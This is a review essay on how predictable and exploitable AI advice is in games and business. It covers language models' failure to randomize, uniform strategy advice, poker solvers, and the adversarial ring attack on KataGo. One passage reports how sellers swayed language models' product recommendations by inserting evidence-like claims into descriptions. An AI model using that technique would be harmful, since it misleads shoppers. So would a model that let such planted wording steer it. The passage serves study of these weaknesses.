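Handina and colleagues prove that in some games, no method can guarantee the planner both close to its commitment value when the advice is good and low regret when the advice is bad, against every no-regret learner. Even if the opponent adapts within a known period, confirming the advice can take about as many rounds as finding the commitment without it.

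They do offer a weaker guarantee. If the planner knows how quickly the opponent adapts and how much regret he tolerates, it can try the advice, check the results and return to ordinary learning if they are bad. It then does at least as well as in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a long-run pattern of play that can arise when both sides use no-regret methods. Against some learners, good advice lets the planner do strictly better. But a game can have many such equilibria, and the planner may only be guaranteed to do as well as in a poor one.

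In a simulation of rangers protecting elephants from poachers, the method benefited from correct advice and fell back on safer play when the advice was wrong. The simulated poachers followed a learning rule and did not try to deceive the rangers.

### What deception costs the deceiver

A deceiver has to pass up good responses while the planner is learning. In the two-by-two game, suppose the leader tests the follower by playing up 40% of the time. Right would give him 0.6, but to keep up the pretense he plays left and gets 0.4. Over twenty such tests, he gives up 4 points. If she then commits to always playing down, he gains 0.5 per round compared with being honest, so he needs eight rounds to make up the loss and should be honest if he expects to leave sooner.

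The planner can raise this cost by reacting slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the follower values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *γ* of the same payoff now, perhaps because he may not be there to receive it. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the leader waits *D* rounds before using what she observes, his behavior today can't affect anything earlier, so the most he can gain from misleading her is

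*γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*).

He will never accept a loss above this limit in the current round. With *γ* = 0.9, a delay of 38 rounds brings the limit below 0.2, so he responds honestly when the leader plays up 40% of the time. He may still lie when she plays up closer to 50% of the time, because he loses less by lying then. The leader can therefore commit to playing up 40% of the time and get 2.4, close to the 2.5 she would get with full knowledge.

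A patient opponent is much harder to discourage. With *γ* = 0.99, the same limit requires a delay of 619 rounds. Waiting also slows the planner's learning, so Haghtalab and colleagues design methods that minimize the loss from the delay and tolerate small errors in the follower's responses. Their results imply that retraining an AI adviser after every encounter makes deception more attractive, because the deceiver benefits sooner.

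If the opponent is as patient as the planner, learning can be useless. Suppose a customer values a weekly service at either $10 or $4, with equal probability. Charging $10 earns the seller $5 a week on average, and charging $4 earns $4. Starting at $10 and cutting the price for customers who refuse does no better, because a patient customer who values the service at $10 will refuse too, so as to get the lower price later. More generally, no pricing policy earns more than the best fixed price against a patient, strategic buyer whose valuation stays the same. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this result the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*

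They also show that pricing is unusual. In randomly generated leader-follower games, the probability that learning helps the leader approaches one as the number of possible kinds of follower grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. The leader must know how likely each kind is and commit in advance to how she will use what she learns. Without that commitment, the follower has reason to hide information, as when a worker holds back for fear that a good month will raise his quota, which economists call the ratchet effect. The result also concerns the leader's average payoff. Earlier work that Albert and colleagues discuss found that, under conditions their games also meet, a leader who cares only about the worst case gains nothing from learning.

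Deception is therefore least likely when opponents are impatient, meet the planner only a few times or don't know that it is learning. It is also unlikely when each false response requires a large sacrifice, such as passing up a valuable target. False identities that are easy to create remove much of this protection, because a deceiver can experiment through accounts with little at stake and use what he learns where the stakes are high.

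## How predictable the advice of language models is

An opponent with an exact copy of the planner's AI adviser can run it and read the advice, but he may not need one. If a language model gives nearly the same answer whenever someone describes the same kind of problem, he can learn that answer by asking a similar model a few times. What he learns about one user may then work against others who rely on the same model. Researchers have measured how repetitive models are in simple games and how similar their business advice is, but they have much less evidence that opponents have benefited from this predictability.

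### A game with one large prize

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people. Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's prize first, then the column player's.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

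In equilibrium, the row player plays top exactly half the time, even though the $80 prize makes top tempting, and would do so if the prize were $20 or $8,000. The row player's odds have to keep the column player from gaining by favoring left or right, so they depend only on the column player's prizes. If the row player plays top with probability *p*, the column player expects 20 − 10*p* dollars from left and 10 + 10*p* from right, which are equal when *p* is one half.

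The large prize instead changes the column player's odds of playing left. If the column player plays left with probability *q*, the row player expects 10 + 70*q* from top and 20 − 10*q* from bottom, which are equal when *q* is 1/8. With a prize of $40 the column player would play left a quarter of the time, and with $20 half the time. The game therefore separates players who go for the large prize from players who consider what their opponent can predict.

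Foster tested three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). All six are small or mid-sized, although Foster calls the commercial ones "frontier", and their makers' strongest models might behave differently. Foster started a new conversation for every decision, and varied the letters that stood for the actions and their order in the prompt, since language models often favor a particular letter or position.

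### What the models chose

When the models reasoned before answering, they played top in 95 to 99.7% of replies at the largest prize. Goeree and Holt's human subjects played top at a similar rate, 96%. A column player who expects this plays right and earns $20, compared with $15 in equilibrium. The row player then gets $10 instead of $18.75.

At the smallest prize, $20, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies as row player. The models chose top in about half of all replies, as they would have if they were mixing perfectly, but only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. An opponent who knew which action the user had listed first could have predicted almost every choice.

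The models gave predictable advice even when they worked through the theory. Foster read 68 replies in full, including 16 from Gemma, 12 from Qwen and 20 that Haiku gave as column player. All 48 of these worked through the equilibrium mix, with a few errors by Haiku, and then gave a reason for picking a single action. Some chose "right" because the mix gives it more weight, which turns a probability of 7/8 into a certainty. In one reply, Gemma wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose "top."

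Gemini's answers were inconsistent between the two roles. As row player, it usually predicted that the column player would choose left often enough to make top worthwhile. As column player, it predicted that the row player would try for the large prize, and it always chose right. If both players followed Gemini's advice when the prize was largest, the row player would get $10 almost every time.

The models' answers are partly defensible. The prompt described a one-time choice against an unknown participant and did not mention randomizing. Top and bottom have the same expected payoff against an opponent who is playing the equilibrium odds, so someone who asks once and faces an opponent with no information loses nothing by playing top. Players lose when many people ask, or one person asks many times, and an opponent learns the pattern. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 13% of the replies that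 Foster searched, so at least one model had information about the original experiment, and models may choose differently in a game that is new to them.

### Giving the models a random number

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to request a number and how to use it. To measure exploitability, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and used the other to calculate how much that action would earn. The gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

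| Model | Decisions in which it requested a number, at the two larger prizes | Share of top at the largest prize, with the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
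| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, an informed opponent could still gain about 4 to 14% against four of the models. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero. That is encouraging for Haiku, but Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's, which Foster could distinguish from zero only because Qwen made four times as many decisions. The opponent also needs little information. Against the commercial models, Foster chose the opponent's action from only five replies to each prompt.

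The two most exploitable models failed in different ways. Gemma requested a number in 98% of decisions at the smallest prize, where its reasoning favored no move, but almost never at the larger ones. Nemotron requested a number nearly every time but used the wrong odds. As column player at the largest prize, it played left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, so an opponent who always played top could expect about $31 instead of $18.75. Each choice was unpredictable, but that did not protect Nemotron enough because, as with the fair coin in the patrol example, the odds did not fit the payoffs.

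Foster's percentages measure what the opponent gains, which can differ from what the planner loses in a game that is not zero-sum. A row player who plays top half the time, as in equilibrium, averages only $15 if the column player always plays right. Playing top one time in eight guarantees an average of $18.75, the same as in equilibrium. A planner who wants protection above all would do better to ask for these maximin odds, and a model that is good only at finding the equilibrium would serve that planner poorly.

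### Following stated odds

A model that plays badly may have picked the wrong odds or failed to carry out the right ones. To isolate the second problem, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

Without the tool, the models that reasoned before answering responded to the instruction by choosing the likelier letter. Haiku, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma chose it every time the odds were unequal, and Luna chose it in all but 6 of 960 replies. With the tool, all six models came close to the stated odds. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

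This suggests that when the planner can work out the right odds separately, it should give them to the model along with a randomizer, or skip the model and let the randomizer choose. Leaving the odds to the model is riskier and requires checking how often the model picks each action before relying on it.

Yang and Zhang (2025) had already found the same failure in larger models. In *Failure to Mix*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45% and "0" otherwise, and it answered "1" in 2 of 100 attempts. All seven other models they tried also switched abruptly from one answer to the other when the requested probability passed about 50%. Their later tests included GPT-5, which, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, was its maker's leading model at the time. Raising Gemini's temperature, the setting that makes a model's wording more varied, to its maximum had essentially no effect.

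A model that sees its own earlier choices corrects for them too regularly, which makes its next choice easier to predict. When Foster showed the models their previous choices and told them to pick each letter half the time, five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so an opponent who had seen nine choices would have known the tenth. Similarly, when Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers in one reply, with a 15% chance of "1" for each, most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than would happen by chance.

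They also tried a business problem. A startup and a larger rival each choose between a luxury product and an affordable one. The startup earns $10 million if it chooses luxury and the rival chooses affordable, $15 million the other way round, and nothing if they choose the same. The rival wants to drive the startup out of business. If that means keeping the startup's earnings as low as possible, the startup should choose luxury 60% of the time, which brings in $6 million on average whatever the rival does.

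In the reply that Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the $15 million was the obvious temptation, that the rival would see this and choose affordable, and that the startup should therefore choose luxury. This is the argument between Holmes and Moriarty, stopped after three steps. A rival who takes a fourth step also chooses luxury, and the startup earns nothing. The models' choices changed erratically as Yang and Zhang varied the payoffs, so they are hard to predict from theory, but a rival who knows the payoffs can ask the model the same question.

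### A random string in place of a tool

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, propose making a model's choices less predictable by changing only the prompt. The model first writes a random-looking string of characters and then uses it to make the choice. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might number rock, paper and scissors 0, 1 and 2, and write "k7Qz". The standard codes for these characters, 107, 55, 81 and 122, add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the model plays scissors.

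This works because a model's habits in choosing moves, such as favoring rock, have little to do with its habits in writing strings, and the arithmetic reduces the remaining bias. Misaki and Akiba prove that the choice approaches the intended odds as the string gets longer, provided no character is too predictable. In their tests, two models known for long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the accuracy of an ordinary random number generator.

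A model then played 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten strong programs designed to find patterns. Only the programs could see the full history of play. With the string method, the model finished about even on average. It did worse when prompted only to choose at random, and it consistently lost when the prompt left the choice entirely to it.

The test measures only how well a model follows known odds, since the right odds in rock-paper-scissors are well known. It doesn't show that the method would have helped Nemotron, which randomized at the wrong odds. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do the arithmetic, and the bias returns if a model uses only the first character of its string. Like other draws made in software, the string gives no protection against an opponent who can reproduce it, so an outside randomizer is still better.

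### How people compare

People are not good at randomizing either. Foster summarizes the research as showing that in laboratory games, a group's overall frequencies often come close to equilibrium while its individual members depart from it. Professional tennis players, like penalty takers, come closer to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, people tend to open with rock, and they often repeat a move that won and change one that lost.

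The effect of an AI adviser depends on how predictable the person would have been without it. Someone who would have played top for the $80 anyway doesn't become more predictable by asking a model that recommends top. If that person used Haiku and a randomizer, they would be much harder to exploit. A professional penalty taker who followed a model's single best answer would probably become easier to exploit.

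An opponent who learns a model's habits can also use that knowledge more widely than one who learns a person's. Separate copies of a model share all their habits, while one person's habits help predict another's only where people share them, as they did in Goeree and Holt's game. Foster calculated that two copies given the same prompt as row players at the largest prize would agree 90 to 99% of the time without a randomizer, compared with 50% in equilibrium. With the randomizer, agreement fell to about one half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

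### Better at predicting than at being unpredictable

The same models can be good at finding patterns in others. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer programs. They had four language models play the same programs under matching conditions. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Others adapted by tracking the player's habits and countering the move they predicted.

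Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Neither people nor models beat the most complex rule. People and models generally won less often against the adaptive programs, even though a player who worked out how those programs predicted moves could have beaten them every time.

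To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best program for people tracked how often the opponent played each move. The one for the Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT 5.1 used a more detailed record. None of these programs allowed for an opponent who was modeling the player in return. They are only hypotheses about how the players think, but they match the finding that the stronger models predict a simple opponent better than most people do and have no comparable advantage against one who is predicting them.

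The study also contains a hint that models from different companies behave alike. The program that best described one of the three stronger models described the other two nearly as well after the researchers refitted its numerical settings. An opponent who has studied one leading model may therefore know a good deal about another, at least in this game. All the researchers worked for Google, which makes Gemini, and these models are now more than a year old.

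### The same advice for every company

Few business decisions come with a table of payoffs. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, looked for sameness in ordinary management advice. They asked seven leading models to choose between two options in each of seven common dilemmas, with 50 runs for each model:

- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
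- centralizing or decentralizing authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- offering something distinctive or competing on cost
- replacing workers with technology or helping them with it

The models mostly made the same choices. They strongly favored distinctive products over low cost, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. They clearly differed only on exploring versus exploiting. Romasanta and colleagues call this kind of shared advice "trendslop", meaning that it follows fashionable ideas at the expense of the company's circumstances. They think it comes from the models' training text, in which words such as "collaboration" have much better associations than "commoditization".

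They then tried to shift ChatGPT's answers in two sets of more than 15,000 trials each. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward, moved the share of favored answers by less than 2% on the dilemmas about distinctive products and helping workers. On the other five dilemmas, it moved the share by an average of 22%, in either direction. Most of this effect came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favored answer 19% less likely. Details about the company, which ought to matter most, moved the share by only 11% on average.

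These figures show that the advice is fairly uniform, but not that it is bad. Helping workers with technology may be the better choice for most companies, so an adviser who often recommends it may often be right. Romasanta and colleagues liken the models to junior consultants who repeat whatever is popular, but they did not compare the models with human consultants. The forced choice also somewhat exaggerates how uniform ordinary advice is, because ChatGPT often recommended doing both when it did not have to choose.

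*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small pilot replication with 240 runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas, found more variation. Both models responded strongly to context, and specific details about an organization could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The pilot is too small to settle the matter, but it raises a problem for one of Romasanta and colleagues' suggestions, having the model argue for the unfashionable option. When the prompt directly told the models to argue against their usual preference, Claude Sonnet failed to do so 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5%.

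Uniform advice shows that a planner may be predictable, but separate evidence is needed to show that a rival can exploit this. The rival would have to know that the planner had asked a model and followed its answer, find a plan that did better because of this, and carry it out in time. The trendslop study tested none of these steps. Suppose most companies in an industry follow advice to make distinctive products. A rival that foresees this could sell low-cost products with less competition, but only if it can produce them cheaply and its competitors don't quickly change their plans.

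### Why shared advice attracts opponents

An opponent can profit from studying a habit of a popular model even when studying the same habit in one person would lose him money. In Foster's game with the $80 prize, knowing that a row player always plays top is worth $5 a game to the column player. Suppose that finding this out costs $500. Against one user who plays ten games, the column player gains $50, for a net loss of $450. Against a hundred users of the same model who each play ten games, he gains $5,000, for a net profit of $4,500.

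Foster compares this danger to *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of one algorithm by many decision makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can make a group's decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgment. This can happen without an opponent, because members who share an algorithm also share its errors. An opponent can do further harm by looking for those errors and exploiting them. Foster did not test whether real opponents learn to do this, or whether a model's tendencies carry over from one setting to another.

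*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which a well-known brand dominated language models' product recommendations. The researchers kept the specifications identical and added sales language to the description of a fictional competitor. Language that resembled evidence, such as references to clinical trials or customer testimonials, ended the well-known brand's dominance 50 to 73% of the time. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were low, did so only about 10 to 13% of the time.

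A seller could therefore influence the advice many shoppers get without seeing their conversations, but the wording has to suit the model. For one of the three models, moderate claims of authority succeeded 55% of the time and aggressive ones only 9%. These figures cover only what the models recommended, and a seller would profit only if shoppers followed the recommendations.

### Offsetting the advice in advance

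A rival can also adjust what he tells the model's user, without interfering with the model itself. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) analyze an adviser who knows what a person's AI assistant will say but may not know whether the person will ask it. The adviser wants the person's final estimate to match a target, which may be the truth or a value that serves the adviser's own interests.

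Suppose a buyer thinks a machine is worth $100,000 and an AI assistant would predictably agree. The seller wants the buyer to settle on $120,000, and the buyer weighs every available estimate equally, including the seller's.

| What the seller expects | Figure the seller names | Buyer's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer never asks the AI | $140,000 | $120,000 |
| The buyer always asks the AI | $160,000 | $120,000 |
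| The buyer asks half the time | about $146,000 | about $115,000 after asking, $123,000 otherwise |

A seller who is sure that the buyer will ask the AI exaggerates more, so the AI's sound advice makes no difference to the result. If the seller is unsure, no single figure achieves the seller's target both when the buyer asks and when the buyer doesn't. This uncertainty makes the seller less accurate but protects the buyer only modestly, since the buyer's estimate still averages about $119,000.

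The seller's best adjustment grows as the buyer becomes more likely to ask the AI. It is largest when the buyer's trust in the AI is moderate, because there is little to offset when trust is low, and the buyer hardly listens to the seller when trust is very high. The seller can offset only the part of the AI's advice that he can predict, so a buyer gains something from asking for advice that draws on information the seller doesn't have.

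The model assumes that the buyer takes the seller's figure as an honest estimate. A buyer who noticed that sellers name higher figures to people who use AI could discount those figures, and the buyer and seller would again be trying to predict each other. The results therefore apply best where people trust the adviser, such as a doctor or an employer's forecasting system, or where they have not yet noticed that the figures are adjusted.

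Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online experiment in which 69 people made forecasts for a city, received advice and then revised their forecasts. When they had advice from two AI sources, they still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. One source then shifted its advice to cancel the other's known error, using a simple rule that ignored the participants' first forecasts. The final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unadjusted advice, though still not exact. The experiment shows that offsetting can change what people conclude even when the rule is crude. The adjustment was meant to help the participants, but an adviser with worse intentions could use the same method.

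## What game-playing AI shows about strength and exploitability

Games allow a cleaner test of AI advice than business or security does, because the rules are fixed and the results are clear. Programs now beat top professionals at poker, Go and chess, but a program that strong can still lose to an opponent who has studied it. These programs have also changed how people play, but the changes haven't always made people harder to predict.

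### How poker programs become hard to exploit

The standard way to build a strong poker program is counterfactual regret minimization, in which the program plays a huge number of hands against itself and records how much better other actions would have done. In the invented penalty game, for example, suppose the kicker shoots right and the keeper dives right, giving the kicker a 70% chance of scoring. Shooting left would have made it 95%, so the program adds 25 to the kicker's regret for left. In each new round, the program chooses each side for the kicker with a probability proportional to that side's total regret, counting negative totals as zero. The keeper learns in the same way. Their strategies may keep shifting from round to round, but their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

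This works because both sides are no-regret learners. Suppose that, after many rounds, neither could have gained more than *ε* per round by always playing the same action. The kicker's best single action against the keeper's average mix earns at least the value of the game, so the kicker's average result is at most *ε* below that value. Always making the best single dive would have let the keeper lower this result by at most another *ε*. The kicker's average mix therefore has an exploitability of at most 2*ε*, and *ε* shrinks as the rounds continue.

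In poker, the program keeps separate regrets for each decision point and weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead there. Going through every possible hand each time would take too long, so many programs sample one sequence of play at a time, as *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) explains.

The resulting strategy is "balanced", meaning that an opponent can't work out the player's cards from the bets. *PokerBench* (2025) describes an unbalanced player who bets everything only when holding two aces, the best starting hand. An opponent who knows this folds everything except two aces, so the player's aces win very little.

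The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot on the last round. The opponent can fold or risk $100 to win $200. If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) dollars on average, which is zero when *b* is one third. A player who never bluffs wins only the existing pot, because the opponent always folds. If half the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains an average of $50 per call.

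### What poker players learn from solvers

Poker players study with solvers, programs that compute approximate equilibrium strategies. A solver might recommend betting a certain hand 33.4% of the time, but it doesn't explain why. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) therefore calls solvers "silent oracles". The full strategies fill huge files that people can't read. In *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019) used machine learning on such strategies to extract a simple rule that people can apply at the table.

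A player who oversimplifies a solver's advice loses the protection it provides. If the solver recommends bluffing with each weak hand a third of the time, and the player rounds this down to never, every bet reveals a strong hand. Language models made the same mistake when they turned probabilities into a single choice.

There is little public data comparing professionals' play before and after solvers, so it is hard to say how much solvers have changed it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes professional play as grounded in equilibrium reasoning, but this is a description, not a measurement. According to *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023), professionals generally recommend combining balanced play with exploiting opponents' habits. That paper proposes a standard format for recording hands, which could make the missing data easier to collect.

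### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomize and could publish its strategy. But Go is too complicated for any known program to play perfectly.

KataGo, a free program that David Wu created, is much stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. In Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating it:

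1. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings.
3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, which then searched more and more.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, that adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over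 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions took more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, so more search was not a practical defense.

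Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and amateurs could beat it at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. Other people used the attack against several other leading programs.

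### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, Wu's team started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. One of the resulting versions won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board mainly through small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. They then trained a new adversary against each finished program.

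| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to stop one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which gave away two stones for no good reason and lost 91% of games when it searched 512 positions per move.

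The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, learning to resist the attacks also took only one-eighteenth as much computing as finding them. But an attacker could still study the finished program and look for another variant of the attack.

More recent networks seem to handle rings better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used positions from 24 existing games, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. KataGo gained transformer networks in summer 2026. *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer mistakes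 in complicated fights.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. But he calls the research problem "still unsolved" because nobody knows how to make a network reliable in every such position. In *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the obvious attacks no longer work, though he believes many less obvious ones exist. A newly trained adversary might therefore still beat the 2026 networks.

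### Why average strength does not measure the worst case

Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up once in 10,000 ordinary games. This barely affects its ranking, even if it loses every one of those games. But if it does always lose them, an opponent who can steer 95 of every 100 games into such a position wins at least those 95. The program's own training may not correct the mistake, because the position is just as rare when it plays itself.

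Researchers can't calculate KataGo's exploitability, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An adversary's win rate gives only a lower limit on it. If the players alternate colors, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so a program that loses 97% of its games to an adversary has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. If an adversary fails to beat a program, the program may be safe, or the adversary may not have searched well enough. For the same reason, in a poker game too large for exploitability to be calculated, a program's wins against professionals don't prove that it is close to equilibrium.

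Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes KataGo's weakness, since the transformer network had the same weakness. In theory, some idealized forms of self-play reach an equilibrium, but the practical version gives a program little reason to explore strategies it would never use itself. Wang and colleagues suggest regret minimization or training against a varied population of opponents as alternatives. Related methods have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger tree of possible games than Go, but that doesn't show they would remove the weakness in Go.

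### What Go professionals learned from AI

Human Go players gained from studying with these programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a study by Shin and co-authors, used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million decisions by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved significantly after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more novel moves, which may partly explain the improvement.

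A move that no professional had played before can still be easy to predict, because it may be the first choice of a program that every opponent owns. A program also graded the decisions, so "better" partly means closer to what such programs recommend. Suppose ten players each have a different favorite opening, and all switch to the one a program prefers. Their play is new compared with the old records, but an opponent now has to prepare for one opening instead of ten.

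There is some evidence of such convergence. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking AI in board games to players using fewer patterns. It also cites a study in which professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilized. Once a set of openings stops changing, an opponent has more time to learn it.

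In their own study, they measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They repeatedly added a stone at random and used KataGo to see which areas changed hands together. By this measure, the complexity of professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and remained elevated afterward. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. Complexity is also a poor measure of unpredictability or skill, since random moves produced even more of it for most of the game.

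Morse thinks AI has made Go openings less dependent on memorizing long sequences. Players learned from AI that they can interrupt almost any standard pattern and play elsewhere if the rest of the board justifies it. A player who understands this has more ways to surprise an opponent than one who copies the sequence the program rates highest. But Morse says he doesn't know much about how top professionals work with AI, so his account is weaker evidence than the game records.

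### Preparing with the same engine

An opponent can also use a program's advice against it. In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, a starting advantage of about 18.5 points. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of one corner, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The sequence is very hard to play without preparation, but according to Morse, Shin had memorized KataGo's own answers to it.

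羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Shin as saying that his opening plan was very successful, although he later thought he was losing. He won that game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. The match shows how useful a copy of the opponent's program can be for preparation, but it does not show that KataGo was exploitable, because even a perfect player would probably lose to a perfect opponent who started 18.5 points ahead.

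Chess players also prepare with engines, and both sides can consult the same one. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which analyzes grandmasters' games, finds that engine preparation leads several of them to play identical moves for a while before their games diverge. But a grandmaster's most common opening with a given color usually accounts for only 2 to 5% of games. That figure may understate how predictable grandmasters are. The study divides openings into 3,627 classes based on both players' moves, so a player who always answers a given first move the same way can still appear under many classes.

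*Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) finds that the choice of first move fluctuated from 1900 to 1960 and then tended to stabilize. This change began decades before engines could compete with grandmasters, so engines are not the only reason chess players choose similar openings.

A player who expects the opponent to know the engine's first choice can play a slightly weaker move instead. Suppose the first choice gives an average score of 56% against an unprepared opponent and 50% against a prepared one, while a weaker move that nobody has studied gives 54%. The weaker move is better if the chance that the opponent has prepared for the first choice is above one third, because the first choice then averages less than 54%. But if the player uses the weaker move regularly, opponents will prepare for it too. Varying between several good moves is harder to prepare for,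 since two reasonable moves at each turn produce 1,024 possible sequences over five turns by each side.

Game records don't show how often grandmasters do this on purpose, because they don't include what either player had prepared. A similar choice affected the first game of Shin's match. KataGo's first move was very unusual, and Morse recalls Shin saying afterward that he took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him. Shin played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. Morse thinks the move may have been a random choice or the result of an unusual setting, so Shin may have mistaken it for a strategy.

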